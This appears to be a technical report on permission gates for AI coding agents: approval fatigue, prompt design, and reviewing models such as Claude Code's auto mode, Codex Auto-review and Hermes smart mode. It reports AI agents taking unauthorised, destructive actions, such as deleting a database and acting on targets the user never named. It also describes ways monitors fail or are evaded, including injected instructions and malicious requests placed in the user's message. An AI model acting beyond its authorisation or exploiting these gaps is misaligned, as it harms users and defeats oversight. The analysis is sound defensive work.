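A well-meaning agent can accept a refusal and change its plan, but a compromised agent learns only that this attempt failed, and perhaps why. Withholding the reason would do little to stop a compromised agent, because even a bare error reveals the failure. It would also keep well-meaning agents, which are far more common, from learning what they need to choose a safer action. It makes more sense for the gate to give the reason and alert a person if the attempts continue.

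The alarm should pause the agent before alerting anyone. Otherwise the agent can keep working long after someone has acknowledged the alert, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. The person who responds will need the refused commands in order, the actions between them, and whatever the agent read shortly before the first refusal. If that includes a stranger's web page containing instructions, the developer should end the session and discard the container, because the same text could steer the agent again.

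Some refusals justify an alert the first time. For example, the laptop agent has no reason to look for login keys while it fixes tests, so a single attempt should trigger one. Timeouts should stay out of the count, or the alarm will go off whenever the developer is away. Hermes records the outcome in a separate field, so a plugin can easily identify denials without parsing messages. But the plugin runs inside the agent's own process, where a compromised agent could disable it. It should therefore send each record to a program outside the container that counts the denials and can stop the container.

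If an attacker's first command passes the gate, no refusal alerts the developer. A log without refusals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. The developer still needs alerts from the proxy and the cloud account, which can record what the agent did after the gate approved the command.

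## Making a person's approval count

In the earlier formula for accidents, *a* is the share of flagged harmful commands that the person reviewing them approves anyway. An operator can lower *a* by changing the content of the prompts, how often they appear, and who answers them.

### What a high approval rate means

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the approval rate as 97%.

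Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, who auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, though The Decoder describes this increase as small. Anthropic thinks they supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes off track. This can work if the agent drifts over several minutes, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

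A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99% of all requests. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them a harmful request and see whether they refuse it.

Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

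The testers had no project of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. Anthropic also published the result to support changing the default from manual prompts to automated review. But 13.6% is so low that the problem would be serious even if the true rate were much higher. In the earlier illustrative example, where patterns flag 80% of 20 accidents, a reviewer who stopped 13.6% of the flagged accidents would let 17.8 of the 20 through on average, rather than 8.

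The approval rate would hardly reveal the difference between this reviewer and a good one. Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful prompts the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless ones they refuse. The probability that an approved command is harmful is then

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

The table assumes 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful, and reviewers who refuse 3% of harmless commands.

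| Reviewer | Harmful commands approved | Approval rate | Chance that an approved command is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 13.6% of harmful commands | 8.6 of 10 | 96.9% | 0.9% |
| Refuses 90% of harmful commands | 1 of 10 | 96.1% | 0.1% |

Before review, each command has a 1% chance of being harmful. Approval from the attentive reviewer lowers that chance to 0.1%, but approval from the inattentive reviewer lowers it only to 0.9%, so it carries almost no information.

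### When people do pay attention

People do much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. They missed about one threat in three, a far smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed, but about 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew to look for them. They also blocked many harmless commands, refusing a routine command that clears build output 45% of the time. The game is informal evidence, but it fits the idea that people stop looking when threats are rare.

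Developers report something similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so attention seems to depend partly on what the request is for.

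Older research on browsers also suggests that fatigue isn't inevitable. In 2013, *Alice in Warningland* reported on more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Such a warning normally appears when there is a specific reason to suspect a site, whereas a coding agent may ask permission to run a routine script.

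Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people give more considered answers about what they want done than about a line of shell code. It doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since people often reject a plan just because they want something different.

### Why rules set in advance may not help

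People who answer prompts badly may do better if they decide in advance, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

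One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Unauthorised actions blocked | Prompts per person | Unauthorised actions approved when prompted |
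|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

After adjustment, advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In the automated review group, the model referred all seven unauthorised actions to the participants, so the group's 53.9% also reflects human decisions.

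The rules performed poorly mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead under advance rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, because "unauthorised" here means outside the assigned task. For example, all 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. Excluding that action, the group with advance rules still approved 61% of the unauthorised actions it was asked about, compared with 32% in the group that approved everything individually. Yan's experiment can't show why the groups differed. It also used a scripted day with no real consequences and was too short to test fatigue, since the group with the most prompts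 answered only 18.

Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so an operator shouldn't take users' confidence as evidence of protection.

A rule set in advance helps when it decides the matter without asking the person again. In Yan's study, choosing "never" for private data would have blocked every unauthorised reading without blocking any required action, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". The laptop developer's rule against force pushes is a better model because it blocks them without a prompt. "Ask" is the right choice only if the answer depends on details that will be available later and the person asked will look at them.

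### Showing what an action would complete

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out the information that would reveal the harm. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file.

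*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four approval screens. The study assigned 20 volunteers to each screen, and each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
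|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the reviewer would read on the last screen that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that sending it would give them to the auditor. The statement would link to the steps that support it, and the reviewer would have to compare it with the original restriction.

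Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with that screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may be no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen, perhaps because one sentence can't convey how data passed through several files.

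The extra information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the results may understate this problem in practice. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the same rates held, people shown the fullest screen would stop about 3 more unsafe requests than people shown the short description, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably refuse less often, but they would also miss more of the unsafe ones.

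### Prompting where containment ends

If a good prompt takes 33 seconds to read, 100 a day would take 55 minutes, and few developers would keep reading them. Five a day would take less than three minutes. An operator therefore has to remove most prompts before improving the rest.

Containment can remove most approval prompts, as it did in Claude Code, where it cut them by 84%. A person should still decide when an action would have effects outside the contained area or would destroy something inside it that nobody can restore.

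*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose coding agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. The agents must always ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because a change to their own configuration there could loosen their permissions. They also need approval to submit a workflow, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

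For the laptop agent in its container, reading files, running tests and editing code that Git has already saved don't need approval. Three kinds of action do:

- deleting or overwriting work that has no other copy
- merging or publishing code that other people will use
- connecting to a service that isn't on the proxy's list.

Repeated approval of one of these prompts is not enough reason alone to allow the action permanently. Salerno and colleagues warn that the developer may keep approving it because of fatigue or a deadline.

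### What the prompt should say, and who writes it

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than other designs do. Zhong and colleagues linked 31 of their 290 incident reports to prompts that showed commands rather than their effects on files.

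The agent could describe the command's effect in plain language, but its description is least reliable when the agent is mistaken or compromised, which is when approval matters most. If the laptop agent wrongly believes that `src/legacy` is obsolete, it will describe the deletion as removing obsolete code. A compromised agent can write whatever is likely to win approval. Trusted code outside the agent should therefore write the approval prompt, using the command and what that code can check on the machine.

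*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measures how much it matters who writes the description an approver sees. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. They refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that trusted code had generated from the actual request. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would improve as much.

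With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked wrong. A prompt that reveals more gives the approver more to object to, so the prompt should show content as the user would expect to see it. In a separate simulation, the card did not help an approver programmed to believe the agent's explanation until the researchers removed that explanation. A prompt should therefore omit the agent's explanation or label it as unverified.

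Consider the laptop agent's attempt to delete a folder. A poor prompt would be:

```text
Remove obsolete code?
rm -rf src/legacy
[Once]  [Session]  [Always]  [Deny]
```

The heading repeats the agent's mistake as if it were a fact, and "Always" offers a permission that would cover much more than this folder. A better prompt would be:

```text
Delete the folder src/legacy and its 41 files?

Not in Git:     3 files, last changed today
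Still in use:   src/login.py and src/report.py import from this folder
You asked for:  "clear away whatever the project no longer needs"
Command:        rm -rf src/legacy

[Delete once]  [Keep this folder]  [Delete nothing, list files instead]
```

A program can count the files, check which ones Git has saved, and search the project for imports. The third line lets the developer compare the action with the request, and the second line shows that the two conflict. Git's record matters because it helps show whether a deletion can be undone. Salerno and colleagues found that people judge a deletion partly by whether they can undo it, and recommend that prompts include this information.

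The last two buttons also let the person choose between protecting a single folder and ruling out deletion for the whole clean-up. One interviewee refused several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach respected what they had meant. With separate buttons, the gate can pass on to the agent which refusal the person meant.

Trusted code can accurately describe a simple deletion, but it can't always describe what a script will do. When it can't, the prompt should show the effect as unknown and include the script's name, so the developer can read the script, run it in a disposable container or refuse it. A wrong summary presented as certain would be worse than a raw command, because people would have less reason to check what the command does.

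### Tying the approval to what runs

An approval is useful only if the action that runs is the one the person approved. European payment rules already require this for online payments. The code a customer uses to confirm a payment is tied to the amount and the recipient, so changing either one invalidates the code.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that does the same for an agent's actions:

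1. The gateway converts the agent's request into a standard form and stores it.
2. It writes the approval card from the stored version.
3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a fingerprint of that version.
4. The gateway runs the stored request once, and the approval then expires.

The agent cannot change the request after step 1. Many existing products lack this protection. In four of the eight agent frameworks the researchers could test for it, the action could change between approval and execution.

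The phone itself added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the same computer. That may be because the experiments never gave the attacker control of the computer's display. For the laptop developer, a trusted prompt outside the agent's container is probably enough. Hermes's own prompt comes from inside the container, so it doesn't qualify.

The approval should also cover the files the action depends on. If the developer approves the deletion of 41 files and another process adds a file while the prompt is open, the gate should require a new approval. For a software release, the developer can approve a particular Git commit, whose identifier changes if anyone alters the code. Approval to release "the main branch" would instead cover whatever the branch contains when the command runs.

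### Finding someone able to judge

Some decisions need knowledge that the user doesn't have. Translating a command into plain language helps, but an office worker who reads "change the structure of the customer table" may still not know whether that is safe.

The right approver depends on what is uncertain. The developer knows whether the project still needs `src/legacy`. A colleague knows whether the commits on a shared branch matter, and a database administrator can judge whether a migration will lock a table during business hours. If the migration request goes to the developer, the developer can only guess or find the administrator. It is better to send the request straight to the administrator, with the developer's original instruction attached to show what the agent was asked to do.

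Specialists get tired of prompts too. If 200 developers each send a security team five requests a day, the team has 1,000 to answer, which takes more than nine hours of reading at 33 seconds each. A company should therefore send specialists only the few actions that need their knowledge, and use containment or fixed rules for the rest.

A company can also measure whether its approvers are paying attention, using the method Anthropic used on its testers. Occasionally, the gate displays a dangerous command in place of a harmless one and records the answer, but never runs the dangerous command, whatever the person chooses. If reviewers approve most of these test commands, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, even if they say they read every prompt.

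## Using a second model to approve actions

A reviewing model can check the hundredth command of a session as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. The model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and many accidents involve commands that look routine.

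### What a model adds to patterns

A reviewing model can consider not only the text of a command, which is all a pattern matches, but also what the user asked for and what the command would probably do. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewing model can notice that the user never named the job the agent chose, whereas a pattern can't distinguish that command from one that deletes the right job.

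Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should evaluate the script. It should also treat a chain of commands as one action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix.

A reviewing model can therefore catch accidents that nobody wrote a pattern for, and allow a risky command that the user requested. But it still only predicts what a command will do, so its verdict is a heuristic, like the patterns.

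### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a reviewing model, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan, for sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. If a project's settings specify auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting but uses the built-in default instead of the developer's saved choice. That default is now auto mode, so a downloaded repository can switch a developer who had chosen manual prompts to auto mode. Developers can avoid this in the terminal by choosing a mode with the `--permission-mode` option when they start a session, because it overrides settings files.

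Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the user's permission rules, apart from the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. It runs tools on a built-in safe list, such as those that read and search files.
3. It allows file writes and edits inside the project, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
4. It sends everything else to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

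The reviewing model works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it approves the action, the action runs. If not, the model considers the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the miss rate on a set of real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for a default setting. An operator with a production database might prefer the stricter first stage alone.

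Users can change three parts of the reviewing model's instructions: which systems count as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. By default, only the current repository counts as trusted, and more than twenty rules describe what to block, such as disabling logs or running code from an unfamiliar repository.

#### What Anthropic hides from the reviewer

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had approved something earlier. It also removes tool results, since planted instructions usually arrive through them. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's secrets to a website, the reviewer doesn't see the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the upload.

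In Anthropic's tests, giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding those and the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A reviewer that can't see tool results can't check where a target came from. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

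The agent still reads the tool results, so Anthropic scans them separately for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. An attacker then has to get past the scan, persuade the agent, and make it write a command that the reviewer accepts. When the agent delegates work to another agent, the reviewer checks the task before it is sent and the second agent's actions when it finishes. Without the first check, the second agent's reviewer would treat the delegated task as if the user had written it.

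### How OpenAI's Auto-review decides

Codex lets its agent work freely inside a sandbox. The agent has to request approval only to go beyond it, for example to contact a blocked server or edit a file outside the permitted folders. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers most of these requests in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

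| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have required the user to answer 720 requests instead of 3. The snapshot shows convenience but not safety, because it doesn't include how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

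According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, such as looking at a file, but rarely does.

OpenAI therefore gives its reviewer much of what Anthropic withholds. If the agent asks to delete job `abc123`, the Codex reviewer may be able to find earlier output in the transcript that shows who owns it. But the transcript could also include instructions from a stranger's web page, or the agent's mistaken explanation of why the job is safe to delete.

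### Hermes's smart mode

Hermes uses a reviewing model more narrowly. In smart mode, which Nous Research has made the default, the model assesses only commands that match a dangerous pattern. School of DevOps' *Hermes Governance Reference* reproduces the prompt, which contains just the command and the reason Hermes flagged it. The model must answer with one word: approve, deny or escalate. If the model is unavailable, Hermes asks the user.

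The three reviewers differ as follows:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Hermes smart mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | All except safe tools, allowed commands and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox | Commands that match a dangerous pattern |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent's messages | No | Yes | No |
| Tool results | No | Yes | No |
| Main risk | It can't check where a target came from | Planted text or the agent's explanation may mislead it | It can't check what the user asked for |

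In Hermes, smart mode can therefore remove needless prompts but can't catch accidents that the patterns miss. It would help with the laptop agent's command for printing a version number, which triggered a prompt only because it contained an inline script. For `rm -rf src/legacy`, the model can't find out whether the user wanted the folder deleted, so it should escalate. If it approves the command instead, smart mode makes the gate weaker than it would be with the patterns alone.

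All three reviewers can also miss an accident. Suppose the laptop agent overwrites the developer's local database in the project folder. Codex allows the write inside its sandbox, Hermes has no pattern for it, and Claude Code doesn't review it if the agent uses a file tool.

### The companies' own results

Anthropic and OpenAI each published test results in spring 2026:

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
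|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 99.3% caught |
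| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% caught |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant one for accidents because the actions were real. But it is based on only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about 9. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

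This gives (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, or about 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate could be about half the reported rate or nearly twice it, even if the 52 cases were a random sample. They probably weren't, because Anthropic could include only actions that someone had denied or flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

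OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic. The fall from 99.3% to 90.2% on injections comes from adding categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That is plausible, but it means the 90.2% partly measures disagreement about what counts as dangerous. The 99.1% has a similar weakness, because people approve nearly everything, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

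When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the reviewer seldom blocks a harmless action. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes, so a developer could easily get used to overriding them.

#### Newer figures for auto mode

Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more information about the environment. The reviewer now receives the repository's Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. Before a push, it also receives information on whether the destination is public or private. These changes followed a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended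 to attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that a serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. The sample also contained only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

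### AmPermBench and the file-edit gap

The first independent test of auto mode was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete Git branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In each case, the targets the user had authorised were next to similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

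Unauthorised actions got through for two reasons. First, auto mode doesn't review changes made with file tools inside the project. These made up 93 of the agent's 253 changes (36.8%) and included 51 unauthorised actions. Second, the reviewing model allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate actions it reviewed.

If *c* in the earlier formula for accidents is the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer, then *c* = 0.64 and *a* = 0.70. The gate therefore stops only 19% of such accidents, and about 16 of 20 would go ahead. If every harmful action reached the reviewer and it had Anthropic's 17% miss rate, only about 3 of 20 would.

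Ji and colleagues stress that the two miss rates aren't comparable. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, while every request in AmPermBench is deliberately close to the limit of what the user authorised. Some requests are also vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", but vagueness alone doesn't seem to explain the misses. The miss rate was 80.8% even for the most explicit wording and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

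The size of the operation may matter more. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when it covered a wide range of targets. The reviewer may be reacting to large operations instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. But the mix of tasks explains part of the difference, and the benchmark is too small to confirm the cause.

The 36.8% also depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. When the agent couldn't find the usual program for deleting stored files, it edited a project file that listed them, and the researchers counted this as a deletion. In a real cloud account, editing a local list deletes nothing until a program acts on the change. But many teams define their servers in project files that other programs apply automatically, so for them an unreviewed edit can delete a server. The test dates from April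 2026, and the reviewing model has changed since, but *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that version 2.1.288 of Claude Code still skips the reviewer for file operations it allows in the working folder.

### Does a reviewer follow authorisation?

Anthropic's misses and AmPermBench's both suggest that reviewers have trouble judging consent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, though not on auto mode or Auto-review. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions, in which the action is identical and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is legitimate while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager has withdrawn it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half the versions wrong.

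Two of the eight reviewer models judged all 160 test cases correctly. Others did badly, including one built to detect unsafe content, which allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. So a model can tell whether an action is authorised when the evidence is short and complete, but skill at recognising harmful content doesn't guarantee that it can. A long coding session is harder to judge, because the reviewer first has to find the relevant evidence.

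The study also shows how a broken reviewer can look safe. In one run, a small model that had to return its decision in a detailed format blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but in 58 of those cases it had failed to produce a usable answer, which counts as a block. It allowed only 10 of 80 legitimate actions. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, the model still blocked every forbidden action and allowed 71 legitimate ones. Operators should therefore log failed reviews separately from refusals.

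Adding a second reviewer can block many legitimate requests while preventing few errors. In a larger test on formal access policies, the best model wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring approval from another model removed that error, but the second model also refused 171 legitimate requests that the first had approved.

### How much auto mode leaves open

A reviewer can have a good record because the agent rarely proposed anything harmful. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this effect by testing each defence on actions the agent had no need to take. They started from 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. For each task, they generated extra tool calls, such as paying an unknown account while adjusting the rent, and recorded which ones each defence would allow.

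The score weights each unneeded call by its potential harm, so an irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27 times as much as a harmless read. Auto mode left about 30% of the weighted total open. The other four defences left between 8% and 13% open, depending on the model behind them. A list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have left 36% open.

But auto mode also refused only 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate calls (at most 2.5%), while the other defences refused between 5% and 40% of them. This fits its purpose, since Anthropic designed it to block dangerous actions rather than everything a task doesn't need. The tasks weren't programming tasks, and 73% of the labels came from the researchers' own judgement. The result is good evidence that an agent in auto mode still has much more access than its task requires, but it doesn't show how often auto mode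 misses coding accidents.

A smaller finding matters more for security. Sharma and colleagues normally put the instruction to make each extra call in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they tried. This happens because auto mode treats the user's words as authorisation, and it resembles the exercise in which an Anthropic employee pasted in a colleague's malicious prompt. Anthropic now has a category of actions, called hard denies, that the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks. These include sending code or secrets to outside parties.

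### Attacks on the reviewer

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. In Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. That drop of about two thirds is more informative, although the sandbox probably contributed to it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

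Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker can work on the current one. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, describes an attack on auto mode that the researcher Rehberger published in August 2026. A month earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Rehberger's attack succeeded in 3 of 5 runs, and two versions of a variant succeeded in 3 of 5 and 4 of 5. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, since 3 of 5 is compatible with anything from 23% to 88%, but they show that the rate for a determined attacker can be far above zero.

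A reviewing model is harder to evade than a pattern, but an attacker can still influence what it reads. Hiding tool results prevents the reviewer from seeing a stranger's web page, but an attacker who controls the agent still chooses the commands the reviewer sees. Repeated attempts also improve the attacker's chances, so both products limit the number of refusals.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and report that testers misled it into approving commands. They also say it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

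A reviewing model is probably better than patterns alone at preventing accidents, because it can use the request and doesn't need someone to have predicted the command. None of these tests compares the two on the same accidents, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It makes sense to use both. In auto mode, deny rules apply before the reviewer, so the developer can keep the rule against force pushes instead of relying on a model to judge them.

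### What a reviewer should see

The reviewer needs the user's own messages, including any restrictions, and the exact action. If the action runs a script, the reviewer needs the script too. The harness should store the user's messages separately from the conversation it shortens, or the reviewer could lose an instruction to wait, as Summer Yue's agent did.

Facts about the machine are also useful to the reviewer, as long as trusted code collects them. If an agent asked to delete `src/legacy`, the facts that a good prompt gives a person would also let the reviewer see what would be lost, without reading raw tool output that might include a stranger's text. Anthropic's Git status check already works this way. File names and branch names can still contain text that an attacker wrote, so the trusted code should report counts and yes-or-no answers where it can.

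It is best not to show the agent's explanation to a reviewer, whether human or model. Anthropic's reviewer model did better without it. If the model can't tell whether the user consented, it should ask the user.

An operator can test all this with pairs of cases, as Jing and colleagues did. For the laptop agent, both cases in a pair could use the command `git push origin main`. In the first, the developer has written "push this to main when the tests pass", and the tests have passed. In the second, the developer has asked only for the tests to be fixed. A good reviewer allows the first push and blocks the second. The operator should rerun the pairs whenever the reviewing model or its instructions change. Each case should be run several times, because auto mode gave the same verdict on identical input only about 95% of the time in Ajar's tests.
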